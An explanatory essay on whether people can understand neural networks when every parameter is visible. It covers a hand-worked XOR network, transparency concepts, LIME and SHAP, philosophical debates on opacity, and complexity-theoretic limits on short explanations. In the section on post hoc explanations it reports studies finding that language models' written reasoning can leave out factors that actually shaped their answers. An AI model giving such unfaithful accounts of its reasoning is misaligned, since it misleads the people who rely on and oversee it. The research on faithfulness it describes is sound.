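# Can humans understand a complex machine-learning model when they can see all its parameters?

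## What full access to a model provides, and what "understanding" can mean

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on numbers called parameters, or weights. A training procedure adjusts these numbers, example by example, until the program's outputs are close to the ones its makers want. The most capable models today are neural networks, which have millions of parameters in a modest image classifier and billions in a language model. Programmers choose the network's overall structure and write the training procedure, but nobody writes the parameters or decides in advance what any of them is for.

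An engineer can have every parameter of a network and still be unable to say why it labelled one scan malignant and the next benign. People call such a model opaque, or a black box, even when nothing in it is secret. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) traces research on explaining AI back to the expert systems of the 1970s, which ran on hand-written rules. Those rules became so complex that users could not easily follow them either. Interest revived around 2016, partly because networks with many layers had begun to work very well and partly because the European Union had just adopted its data protection regulation.

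Someone with full access to a network can read all its parameters and its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input. They can also change any parameter or activation and run the network again. It is easiest to see how useful this access is with a network small enough to compute by hand.

### A network with nine parameters

A neural network consists of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves the sum z unchanged if it is positive and replaces it with zero if it is negative. The result is the unit's activation, which becomes an input to the units of the next layer.

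Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, work with a network of two inputs, two units in the middle and one output:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

Each input is either 0 or 1. The network has six weights (four 1s in the middle layer, then 1 and −2 at the output) and three biases (0, −1 and 0). The textbook also applies ReLU to the output, which changes nothing for these inputs. Here is what the network does for each possible input.

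| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | max(0, 0) = 0 | max(0, −1) = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| 0 | 1 | max(0, 1) = 1 | max(0, 0) = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 1 | 0 | max(0, 1) = 1 | max(0, 0) = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 1 | 1 | max(0, 2) = 2 | max(0, 1) = 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

A reader who checks these rows has done every calculation the network can make on its permitted inputs. She could finish the table with every sum correct before noticing that y is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Logicians call this function "exclusive or" (XOR). No single step of the arithmetic shows this pattern, and the reader finds it by looking down the whole last column and recognising something she already had a name for.

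Recognising the pattern does not explain how the network produces it. The activation h1 counts how many inputs are on, and h2 stays at zero until both are on. The weight of −2 then cancels the count of two, the one case where counting would give the wrong answer. A person who knows this can answer questions that the table does not cover. Changing the −2 to −1 makes the last row 1, so the network computes "at least one". Changing it to 0 makes the network output the count. A person who has only followed the arithmetic has to redo the table for each change.

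A second network, y = max(0, x1 − x2) + max(0, x2 − x1), gives the same outputs as the first on the four permitted inputs but works differently. On those inputs, one of its units is active only when x1 alone is 1, and the other only when x2 alone is 1. Neither unit counts anything. On the input (0.5, 0.5), which is outside the permitted set, the first network returns 1 and the second returns 0. "Exactly one of the two" therefore describes both networks correctly on their permitted inputs but doesn't explain how either works. Telling them apart requires either examining the parameters or testing a well-chosen extra input. Full access therefore helps here, and anyone who can read the formulas can use it.

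This example makes understanding a network look easier than it usually is, because a person picked the weights by hand, knowing the goal. In practice, a training procedure finds the weights by making many small corrections, each of which reduces the error a little. The person who later opens the network has no one-line goal like XOR to check the parts against.

### The arithmetic of scale

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) estimated that a model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. They left out the parameters that first convert tokens into numbers, and they treated the additional computation that grows with the length of the text as small. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language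 Models* (2026) counts operations the same way for dense networks, which use every parameter to process every token. The pencil network also fits this estimate, since its six weights require six multiplications and six additions, plus two comparisons with zero.

A model with 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, needs roughly 14 billion operations per token. A person doing one operation a second without stopping would take about 444 years to produce one token, and more than 44,000 years to produce an answer of a hundred tokens. Reading the parameters aloud at one a second would take about 222 years.

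These figures rule out stepping through such a model by hand, but they do not settle whether anyone can understand it. People understand engines, for example, without following every part through every moment. Doing all the arithmetic would not be enough for understanding, either. Someone who spent 444 years on it would have one correct output but, like the reader of the table before looking down the last column, no idea what the sums were for. The 444-year figure is also no evidence for or against there being a short account of what the arithmetic does, as there was for the pencil network.

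### What "transparent" can mean

Researchers use "transparent" inconsistently. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of about 400 contributions, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) call a model transparent if it is understandable by itself. Beaudouin and colleagues allow a weaker sense, in which transparency can mean only that someone has made the information available as it stands, whether or not a reader can understand it. The weaker sense is more useful for asking whether openness brings understanding, because the stronger one makes every transparent model understandable by definition.

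Most later work, including the survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, borrows its taxonomy from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Lipton complained that papers called models interpretable without defining the term, and he distinguished three properties that were all called transparency.

Simulatability is a property of the whole model. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. Lipton conceded that "reasonable" is subjective, but he thought the limits of human cognition restrict the ambiguity to a few orders of magnitude. The gap between twelve operations and 14 billion is about nine orders of magnitude, so the language model is not simulatable under any plausible reading of the word. Lipton also noted that a large model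 can take little effort to run. A decision tree, which is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, can have over a million endpoints when it is twenty questions deep. That is too many to hold in mind, but anyone can run a single case through the tree by answering twenty questions.

Decomposability requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation of its own, as when a branch in a decision tree reads "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". The pencil network meets this requirement, since h1 is a count and h2 means "both". Lipton warned against taking such explanations at face value. A parameter's meaning depends partly on what else is in the model, even when the parameter seems to have a meaning of its own. In a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, the weight on flu vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model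 also has inputs for old age, infancy or weak immunity.

Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a single solution. Lipton wrote in 2016 that deep learning had no comparable guarantee, and that researchers did not understand how its training methods worked. This property is less directly relevant to understanding a finished model, because a person could know exactly how training behaves in general without knowing what a particular network learned.

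Lipton concluded from the first two properties that no family of models is readable by nature, although people often call linear models, rules and trees readable and neural networks unreadable. He argued that a linear model with enough inputs, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. The pencil network is an example, since its nine numbers and four-row table are much easier to take in than several thousand if-then rules, even if each rule is in plain English. The expert systems of the 1970s had this problem with rules, even though they contained no learned weights.

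### Which opacity full access removes

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell identified three sources of opacity. A company or government may keep a model secret. The people looking at it may lack the technical training to read it. Or the model may be so large, and of such a kind, that its workings do not match the way people reason, no matter how skilled they are or how much of it they can see.

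Full access removes secrecy as a source of opacity, but not lack of training or scale. Teaching can fix the lack of training, at least in part. For example, a reader who had never met ReLU could follow the table above after one paragraph of instruction. Scale remains a problem even for an expert who can open every file, and it is the source of opacity at issue in arguments over whether people can understand complex models. The three sources call for different remedies, so it is easy to choose the wrong one. Beaudouin and colleagues grant that a court might well need source code and training data in a serious lawsuit over an accident, but they note that in other situations disclosing source code may do little to explain how the system works overall.

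How opaque a model is also depends on who is looking at it. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treat understandability as depending on both the model and the human, and they include the audience in their definition of explainability. Beaudouin and colleagues describe a partly self-driving car that fails to slow down for a cyclist. The driver needs to know that the car has not recognised the cyclist, so that she can brake. That explanation is of very little use to an engineer repairing the fault, who needs logs that the driver could not use. Beaudouin and colleagues also distinguish global explanations, which cover how a whole system works, from local ones, which cover a single decision. The driver's explanation is local, as is most of the information a doctor gets from software about a single patient.

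### Explanations made after the fact

When a model is too large to read, developers usually use post hoc explanation, in which a separate method explains an output after the model has computed it. Three such methods are common.

A saliency map marks the parts of an input, often regions of an image, where a small change would most alter the output. Lipton cautioned that the map describes the model's behavior only near that input, and that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map.

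Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016. It fits a simple linear model to the complex model's behaviour near one case and presents the simple model as the explanation.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, divides the difference between one prediction and the model's average prediction among the input features. Its formula comes from game theory, where it divides a payout among players according to each player's average contribution.

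The pencil network lets us compare such outputs with a known mechanism. If the four inputs are equally likely, the average output is one half. For the input (1, 0), where the output is 1, SHAP assigns each input +¼. For (1, 1), where the output is 0, it assigns each input −¼. The same fact, that x1 is on, counts in favour of a 1 in the first case and equally against it in the second. Both results are correct by SHAP's definition, but a person who saw only one of them would be unlikely to infer the network's rule, which is that exactly one of the two inputs must be on. A linear model fitted to all four cases with equal weight does worse, because it predicts one half every time, as if neither input mattered. LIME gives nearby cases more weight and so would not produce exactly that answer, but no weighting lets a linear formula reproduce XOR. Minsky and Papert proved a closely related limit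 for single units in 1969, which is why the network needs a middle layer.

Researchers judge such explanations by two easily confused standards, which Jacovi and Goldberg distinguished in 2020. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to its reader, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's actual process for reaching its output. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) reports their argument that only faithfulness can be assessed without human judgement.

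The two small networks illustrate the difference. Suppose someone says that the first network "subtracts one input from the other and checks whether anything is left." This is false, because only the second network does that, but the explanation is clear and fits all four rows of the table. Asking readers whether they find it satisfying would not expose the mistake, but running the first network on the input (0.5, 0.5) would.

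Real methods fail in this way too. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) lists LIME among the early techniques whose explanations were often plausible but did not faithfully represent the model's behaviour. Language models can also write out what looks like their own reasoning. *State over Tokens* (2025) collects studies in which this written reasoning left out factors that had affected the answer, and warns that text which reads like a careful derivation can raise people's trust without giving them grounds for it. Lipton had already warned in 2016 that developers who tune explanations to please their audience may end up, deliberately or not, with explanations that are misleading but plausible.

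Faithfulness is hard to measure even with full access to a model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) attributes this to the model's decision-making process being "not directly observable", so that researchers have to rely on proxies, each with its own assumptions. Anyone can record every operation of a network with open weights, but researchers still need proxies because the record doesn't show which of the billions of operations made the difference, or at what level of description to state them.

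A description can also score well on a test by identifying a state without explaining what the state does. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, raise this objection to a recent method that turns a network's activations into English sentences and scores each sentence by how well a second model can rebuild the activations from it. On the pencil network, "both inputs are on" would get a perfect score because it is enough to recover h1 = 2 and h2 = 1, but it doesn't explain that h2's role is to cancel the count.

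### Seeing, stepping through, predicting, saying why

"Can people understand this model?" bundles together at least four questions, and the answers can differ for the same model and the same person.

A person can see a model's parameters only if they have its files. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough storage can see all of them, whether the model has nine parameters or 7 billion.

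Whether she can step through it is Lipton's simulatability, and here the two sizes part. The pencil network takes a minute or so.

Predicting a model's output is a separate ability, and it requires no access to the model's parameters. Someone who has memorised the four rows of the table can predict the pencil network perfectly without having seen a single weight, and a nurse who has worked beside an alarm system for years may know quite well when it will go off. Experimenters who set out to measure simulatability often test prediction instead, by asking people to guess a model's output. Conversely, someone who wrote a chess program may know exactly how it searches for a move and still be unable to predict which move it will play next.

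In the ordinary sense, understanding a model is closest to being able to say why it behaves as it does. Philosophers disagree about how much understanding requires. A modest test is whether someone can answer a new question about the model without simply running it, such as what happens to the pencil network when the −2 becomes −1. A hospital that has every parameter of a diagnostic model can inspect them and use a computer to run the model step by step, but neither tells a doctor why the model flagged her patient.

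## Philosophical arguments about opacity and understanding

Philosophers of science first met this problem in computer simulations. Scientists may write every line of a climate model and still be unable to say which part of the code produced a good or bad result. Some philosophers concluded that people cannot understand such programs and should stop insisting on understanding them. Others think this conclusion depends on a demanding idea of understanding that philosophers need not accept. Both sides' arguments also apply to neural networks.

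### Knowing every relevant step

In 2009 Paul Humphreys defined a process as "essentially epistemically opaque" to a person if her nature makes it impossible for her to know all of its epistemically relevant elements. These are, roughly, the parts of the process that matter to what she can claim to know on the strength of it. "Essentially" sets this apart from ignorance that a lesson or a leaked file would cure. Humphreys was writing about simulations, but Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, takes over his definition for machine learning. Applied to a large network, it yields a short argument:

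1. To understand a process, a person must be able to know all its epistemically relevant elements.
2. No human being can know all the epistemically relevant elements of a network with billions of parameters.
3. So no human being can understand such a network.

The conclusion follows, and if every multiplication counts as relevant, the 444 years of arithmetic needed for a single token are enough to establish the claim about human limits. But the definition does not specify what the elements have to be relevant to. If they only have to be relevant to the question someone is asking, that person might need to know ten elements or ten billion, and nobody can tell which without studying the network.

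Humphreys suggested in 2004 that a process would become transparent if someone slowed it down until a human could, in principle, examine each step. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, objects that a check that is possible in principle could take longer than a human life. She also doubts that the check would achieve much, because following one input to its output may reveal very little about the rest of a program, for instance if that input leads straight to an error message. Even following every step might not reveal how the steps work together, as with the reader of the XOR table. These arguments suggest that counting steps is a poor way to measure understanding, though they don't prove that someone can understand a process without knowing every step.

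Humphreys advised scientists to treat a model as a black box and improve it by trial and error when they cannot remove its opacity. Some writers on medical AI similarly hold that proven reliability can substitute for understanding. Creel thinks Humphreys gives up on transparency too early, since scientists also need to explain their results and catch errors, and a black box is little help with either.

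### Which property makes a network opaque

Philosophers distinguish two ways of failing to understand a trained network. A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, a given input leads to a given output. It is training-opaque if they cannot say how the training data led to its particular parameters.

Writers have attributed the opacity of neural networks to their size, their use of continuous numbers, nonlinear functions such as ReLU, internal units with no assigned meaning, and training by small corrections in random order. One way to test any of these explanations is to add the property to a model that people can understand and see whether they still understand it.

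The pencil network from the previous section has several of these properties. It uses ReLU, its inputs can be 0.5 as well as 1, and its unit h2 corresponds to nothing in the input data. It is still perfectly readable, so none of these three properties is enough by itself to make a network inference-opaque.

The order of training does not affect whether a network is readable. If a random number generator happened to produce the same nine numbers as a training run, the two networks would be identical and therefore equally readable, although one was never trained. Training order does matter for training-opacity, unless the training method reaches the same answer whatever the order of the examples. If thousands of small corrections had produced the weight of −2, nobody could tell by looking at it which examples were responsible, even in a network this small.

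The remaining factor is size, which has been judged sufficient for inference-opacity but not for training-opacity. The claim about training is easy to accept, because if each of a million parameters is a frequency counted from the data, anyone can recompute any one of them.

Size alone doesn't seem to make a model impossible to understand. A linear model with a billion inputs, each 0 or 1, and a weight of 1 on every input just counts how many inputs are 1. Its weights would be tedious to print, but the model is easy to understand. A large model is hard to understand when nobody can summarise it, so the main question is whether a short description of it exists.

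### A description short enough to use

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students learn to understand those lines. Training then produces millions of weights. Although Lillicrap and Kording could read all the weights and compute anything they liked about the network's internal states, they wrote that neither they nor anyone they knew could say how such a network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing at the weights.

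Lillicrap and Kording explain this by comparing games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. People have long tried to distil Go into books, but nobody has found such a short list of rules for it, and any handful leaves out much that would improve play. Lillicrap and Kording think that recognising objects is like Go. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them, and these facts do not follow from any principle. A network that matches human performance has to store a great many such facts. Attempts to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, had mostly stalled at about 100,000 parameters, and people could not understand the shrunken networks either.

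They argue that understanding requires a compact description, and that any description that works as well as the network must include what the network has learned about the world. Most of that knowledge cannot be compressed, so a compact description probably does not exist.

The weak point of this argument is its requirement that the description work as well as the network. Lillicrap and Kording say that a useful description would let programmers write a powerful image recogniser directly, with no training. Anyone can explain how a telephone directory works (the names are in alphabetical order, each with a number beside it), even though the numbers can't be compressed. By Lillicrap and Kording's standard, nobody understands the directory without memorising the numbers. The argument gives a good reason to think that no person could hold in mind everything a large network has stored, but it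 doesn't show that there is no short account of how the network finds and uses it.

Lillicrap and Kording leave open whether anyone can understand a network trained on ImageNet. They allow that someone may eventually do so, but also that it may be impossible, in which case researchers should look for a proof. Mathematical results about compression are relevant to that question. Or it may be impossible only for humans, and a more capable future machine may succeed.

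### Explanations too long to read

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher argued in 2021 that complexity does not make a network less explainable. According to a long-standing view in philosophy, explaining an event means deriving it from general rules and starting conditions. A network's formulas, its parameters and an input together determine the output, so such a derivation exists for every output of every network. The derivation for a large network is longer than the one for the pencil network, but it still counts as an explanation on this view.

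The reasoning is hard to fault on that view of explanation, but it makes very little difference to the doctor who wants to know why the software flagged her patient, because she cannot read a derivation of 14 billion lines. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, avoids this result by defining explainability relative to an audience. A system is explainable to someone only if it comes with an explanation that enables them to understand why it made its decision. They understand if they accept the explanation and can use its information about causes. Fleisher could grant that the long derivation exists but deny that it explains anything to the doctor, so the disagreement is partly about what "explanation" means.

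Creel's own proposal is to stop treating transparency as one thing. She distinguishes three forms of it:

- Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out.
- Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries it out.
- Run transparency is knowing what happened on one occasion, with particular hardware and data.

Her examples show that people can have one kind of transparency without the others. Cosmologists knew which mathematical function two of their standard software packages were supposed to compute, but they discovered coding errors only when they compared the results, so they had functional transparency without structural transparency. When cosmic rays flip bits in the memory of a balloon-borne telescope, the fault leaves no trace in the algorithm or the code, and people can detect it only if they know what happened in that particular run.

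Creel says that someone who has a neural network's weights can in principle follow an image through every unit to the final label. In that sense the person knows how the code works, but not which algorithm training has produced. Creel notes that a machine-learning system has at least two algorithms, the one that guides the training and the one that results from it. When Lillicrap and Kording say that practitioners understand the code, they mean the training code.

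Creel took her distinctions partly from the neuroscientist David Marr, who separated what a system computes and why (the computational level) from the procedure it follows (the algorithmic level) and the physical machinery that carries it out (the implementation level). The two small networks in the previous section are the same at the computational level, since both compute whether exactly one of two inputs is on, but they differ at the algorithmic level because one counts its inputs and the other compares them.

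Carlos Zednik, another philosopher, also starts from Marr's levels. Páez reports that Zednik asks which questions the various people involved with a system are likely to raise, and which elements of the system they need to know to answer them. Under Humphreys's definition, the same network could then be opaque to a developer who has to repair its algorithm but not to a patient who needs only a short computational answer about her risk score. Sorting the questions doesn't answer them, and Creel accepts that some opacity in complex programs will remain.

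### Simple models of complicated ones

Critics say that the simple linear models LIME offers as explanations are only rationalisations of what a network does, and some of them call the result "ersatz understanding". Fleisher restates their objection in what he considers its best form:

1. The simple model does not compute the same function as the network.
2. The simple model's predictions sometimes differ from the network's.
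3. A model with both of these faults probably does not provide a significant degree of understanding.
4. So explanations of this kind do not provide a significant degree of understanding.

Fleisher accepts both faults. A simple model that matched the network perfectly would make the network unnecessary. But he rejects the claim that the faults prevent understanding, because scientists learn from false models all the time. The ideal gas law falsely assumes that molecules do not interact, but a student who learns the law understands something new about gases. One model of why vampire bats share food assumes that the bats reproduce asexually and that there are infinitely many of them. These assumptions remove complications that would hide a bat's long-run benefit from feeding its neighbours.

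Fleisher thinks LIME's departures from the truth are useful in the same way. They keep the explanation simple, show which factors made no difference, and draw attention to the influences people care about. In one case, LIME showed that a classifier good at telling wolves from huskies was relying on the snow in the pictures.

This is a good answer to the objection as stated, because there is no general rule that a false model cannot teach anyone anything. But the comparison with physics is too favorable to LIME. A physicist who uses the gas law knows that molecules interact, and she knows roughly when the law will fail. A loan applicant who reads in a LIME explanation that her existing debts had no importance cannot tell whether this is a fact about the network or a simplification. Fleisher claims only that there is no objection in principle. He notes that LIME may treat a feature as unimportant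 even when a large enough change to it would reverse the decision. He also concedes that LIME and SHAP can disagree about which features mattered most to the same output, and that successful uses of such methods may be rare at present.

Researchers with full access to a network have one advantage over biologists studying bats. If LIME attributes an image's label to snow, the researchers can remove the snow and run the network again to see whether the label changes.

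Páez also thinks that people can understand a complicated model with the help of a surrogate, a simple model such as a short decision tree that stands in for the whole of the complicated one. But he does not think surrogates resemble scientific idealisations. Physicists often simplify because a calculation is too hard for now, and they expect to put the missing detail back later, but putting all the detail back into a surrogate would only reproduce the model that needed explaining. Other idealisations keep only the few causes that made a difference to a phenomenon. Páez argues that surrogates don't fit this pattern either, because a complicated model usually has many equally accurate surrogates that use different features, and nothing settles which one has picked out what mattered.

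Páez concludes that a surrogate is valuable for what people can do with it. In his view, people understand the complicated model to the extent that they can use it, manipulate it and work out what it would have done in other circumstances. He requires that the surrogate approximate the complicated model reasonably well and that tests with users confirm that people can interpret the surrogate.

A surrogate may teach people about a model other than the one it is meant to explain, as one of Páez's own examples illustrates. Jung and colleagues (2017) built a checklist for deciding whether to release defendants before trial, using only their age and whether they had previously failed to appear in court. On a dataset of 165,000 cases, it did about as well as random forests (models that combine many decision trees) trained on 64 features. That might be a reason to use the checklist instead of a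 forest, but it isn't evidence that the forests rely on age and missed court dates, because two models can be equally accurate for different reasons.

Another of his examples comes closer to what he needs. Bastani and colleagues (2017) extracted a decision tree from a random forest that sorts patients by their risk of type II diabetes, then tested whether people could use the tree to answer questions. People did better with the tree than with a list of rules. Their correct answers show that they could read the tree, but those answers apply to the forest only as far as the tree matches it, and the tree performed worse than the forest.

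Even perfect agreement would not reveal the underlying algorithm, as the two small networks with identical outputs show. Páez accepts this limit. The understanding he has in mind is only at Marr's computational level, which does not include the algorithm.

### Understanding the model and understanding the world

According to Páez, a patient could learn from the diabetes tree that lower cholesterol combined with less smoking would affect how the model classifies her. But she cannot learn from the model whether those changes would make her less likely to develop diabetes.

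As Páez presents the philosopher Emily Sullivan's view, an opaque model can still help people understand a phenomenon if adequate scientific evidence links the model to the phenomenon. Sullivan calls the lack of such evidence "link uncertainty". If she is right, people who fail to learn about the world from a network may be blaming its complexity when the problem is missing evidence.

The reverse case supports her. Creel describes Ray Fair's 1978 model, which related American presidential votes to the state of the economy. When the economy is strong, the party in power tends to win. Anyone can follow this, and the correlation is fairly robust, but later writers did not consider it a satisfying theory of elections because it did not explain how the economy affects the vote. A person can therefore understand such a model completely and still not understand why a party wins or loses.

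Sullivan's point shows that people sometimes don't need to understand a large network to learn about a disease or an election from it, but it doesn't show that they can understand the network. The point is less helpful to someone who has to find out why a network made a mistake, because that person needs to understand the network itself.

### From the training code to a theory of training

Lillicrap and Kording conclude that if people cannot understand the trained network, researchers should study the goals, structure and learning rules that produced it. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that this kind of study is becoming a science, which they propose to call learning mechanics. They point out that nothing about training is hidden, since researchers can write down the update rule and measure every weight at every moment. They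 attribute the difficulty to complexity, and believe that simple regularities underlie it.

Some known regularities in training are already useful. Engineers choose how large a correction to make at each step of training (the learning rate) and how many examples to base it on (the batch size). If they double both and take half as many steps, training often follows nearly the same path. Engineers also have a rule for adjusting such settings as networks get wider, so they can tune a small network and carry the settings over to a large one. Someone who knows these rules can answer new questions about training without running it, which they could not do just by being able to read the code.

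For the same reason, Simon and colleagues' paper weakens one of the premises of Lillicrap and Kording's 2019 paper, that practitioners "undeniably understand" the training code. Simon and colleagues say that engineers found today's training methods largely by trial and error, and that no unified framework explains why those methods work. Practitioners in 2019 knew what each line of the code did, but not why running it should produce a good network, and that is still largely unexplained.

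The two papers also treat physics differently. A few quantities such as temperature and pressure describe a gas well, although nobody can track its molecules. Lillicrap and Kording warned against hoping for the same with brains, because gas molecules are interchangeable and brain cells may not be. Simon and colleagues base their approach partly on statistical physics, but they want to use it to predict aggregate features of training. They do not expect their theory alone to explain what the parts of a trained network mean, and they expect it to take considerable time to build up to large language models. Their title is a forecast by 14 researchers who work on the theory and want others to join them.

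The papers do differ on how much of what a network learns can be compressed. Lillicrap and Kording thought that most of what a network learns from the world cannot be. Simon and colleagues suggest that in many cases networks may learn from a small set of statistical facts about the data, though they list identifying those facts as an open problem.

To find out what a trained network is doing, Simon and colleagues look to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the algorithms that networks have learned. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend this work on philosophical grounds, claiming that trained networks contain explanations, which researchers can extract and understand. This is a much stronger claim than that every output has a derivation, because it implies that the network, like the directory, is organised in a way people can grasp. Simon and colleagues describe similar ideas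 as informal working assumptions in the field: that activations encode meaningful features, that circuits combine them, and that the resulting algorithms have a description people can follow. Whether a particular network meets these assumptions is an empirical question.

Argument alone can mostly settle only which sense of "understand" is at issue. If it means knowing every step, nobody understands a large language model, because the computation has too many steps for a person to follow. If it means having a derivation of the output, anyone with the weights and a computer already understands the model, so this sense is of little interest. If it means having a description compact enough to replace the network, understanding looks unlikely for the reasons Lillicrap and Kording gave, though they did not prove it impossible. Most people seem to want something more modest, the ability to answer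 new questions about a network's behaviour without simply running it. These arguments neither rule out that ability nor guarantee it.

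## Mathematical results on short explanations

Lillicrap and Kording suspected that nobody can compress a large network into a description short enough to hold in mind, and they suggested looking for a proof. A proof requires a measure of how short a description can be, and the standard one is Kolmogorov complexity. For a function f, this is written K(f) and is the length in bits of the shortest program that gives the same output as f on every input. The choice of programming language changes K(f) by at most a fixed amount, because a program in one language can run inside a translator written in another.

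### How short a faithful description can be

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation of a model f as a function g that approximates it, and counts g as interpretable if K(g), the length of the shortest program that computes g, is below some threshold. Rao's central theorem is that an explanation significantly simpler than the model must differ from it on at least one input. The proof is that if g matched f on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could not be larger than K(g).

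The theorem is true almost by definition, and it guarantees only that a simpler explanation will be wrong on at least one input, which may be one that nobody will ever enter. Rao also claims that the average error of such an explanation must be above zero. That is wrong when some inputs never occur, because the explanation can make all its mistakes on those.

A counting argument gives a much stronger result for most functions. Ten yes/no inputs have 2^10 = 1,024 possible combinations. A model with a yes/no output can answer each combination either way, so there are 2^1024 possible models. There are only 2^101 − 1 strings of 100 bits or fewer. Even if every string described a different model, fewer than one model in 2^923 would have a description that short.

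Allowing an explanation to make some errors barely helps. A randomly chosen model will agree with a given explanation on about half of the 1,024 inputs, and the probability that they agree on at least three quarters is less than 2^−184. Multiplying this by the number of strings of 100 bits or fewer shows that the chance of at least one explanation that short doing so well is below 2^−83. Rao uses this argument to show that random functions have no good short explanation, but states the result for explanations nearly as long as the full table of answers. At that length the result is false, because an explanation that stored nine tenths of the table and guessed the rest would be wrong on only about 5% of inputs. The argument works for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length.

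Trained networks, however, compute rare functions whose descriptions are far shorter than their full tables of answers. A model with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each can be described in 112 billion bits, plus a short program to run it. A yes/no function of just 40 yes/no inputs has a table of about 1.1 trillion answers, and most such functions have no description much shorter than their table. A model of this size therefore cannot compute most functions of 40 inputs, let alone most functions of a page of text.

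Those 112 billion bits might compress further, and it may be impossible to prove that they don't. No algorithm can compute K for every function. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin also showed in the 1970s that, for any consistent set of axioms, there is a length beyond which nobody can prove from those axioms that a particular object has no shorter program. The proof that Lillicrap and Kording wanted would probably have to be about a narrower kind of description, such as decision trees below a certain size.

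Rao also looks at models whose outputs change gradually as their inputs change. One can describe such a model by dividing the range of each input into intervals and storing one output for every combination. With ten intervals per input, three inputs require 1,000 stored values and a hundred inputs require 10^100. These counts apply only to this method, and many models have shorter descriptions. For example, a single formula describes a straight line, which also changes gradually. Real data also tend to occupy only a small part of the space of possible inputs.

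Rao equates Kolmogorov complexity with the minimum cognitive resources needed to understand a function, which seems doubtful. Consider the rule that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. The rule fits on one line, but mathematicians do not know whether repeating it eventually leads to 1 from every starting number. A telephone directory is long but easy to understand. Kolmogorov complexity also does not depend on how a model works, so it is the same for the two small XOR networks on their permitted inputs.

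### How hard an explanation is to find

Even if a short explanation exists, someone still has to find it. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared types of model by how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about their decisions. They considered three types, all with yes/no inputs and outputs:

- Decision diagrams are flowcharts that never ask the same question twice on one path. Decision trees are a special case.
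- Perceptrons add up weighted inputs and answer yes if the total reaches a cut-off.
- Multilayer networks have ReLU units, like the pencil network.

| Question about a decision | Decision diagram | Perceptron | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would changing at most k inputs reverse it? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Do these particular inputs settle it, whatever the others are? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
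| Is there any set of at most k inputs that settles it? | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest give a yes? | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Fast" means the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The other labels refer to classes of problems for which nobody knows a method guaranteed to be fast, and most computer scientists believe none exists. They also believe Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

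The proof for multilayer networks starts from ReLU units' ability to compute logical operations. In the pencil network, h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) is 1 only when both inputs are on, so it computes "and". The unit max(0, 1 − x) computes "not". With these two units, a programmer can turn any logical formula into a network without making it unreasonably large.

Suppose a town wants to post guards at street corners so that every street has a guard at one end or the other. Deciding whether k guards are enough is an NP-complete problem called vertex cover. Barceló and colleagues build a network with one input per corner that outputs 1 if the chosen corners cover every street. With no guards, the output is 0, and the smallest number of inputs that must change to make it 1 is the smallest number of guards the town needs. A fast method for finding the smallest change that reverses a decision, if it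 worked for every network, could therefore be used to solve the guard problem quickly for every town. Because vertex cover is NP-complete, the method could also be used to solve every other problem in NP quickly.

For a perceptron, a computer can easily determine whether changing k inputs can flip the output. It ranks the inputs by how strongly each supports the current output, changes the top k, and checks whether the output flips.

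These results fit the common belief that trees and linear models are easier to interpret than neural networks. They don't settle which of the two simpler types is easier, because finding a smallest set of decisive inputs is hard even for a decision tree, while counting is hard for a perceptron. This agrees with Lipton's view that no family of models is readable by nature. Barceló and colleagues also show, under a further unproved assumption and a limit on the precision of the weights, that the smallest-change question is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6.

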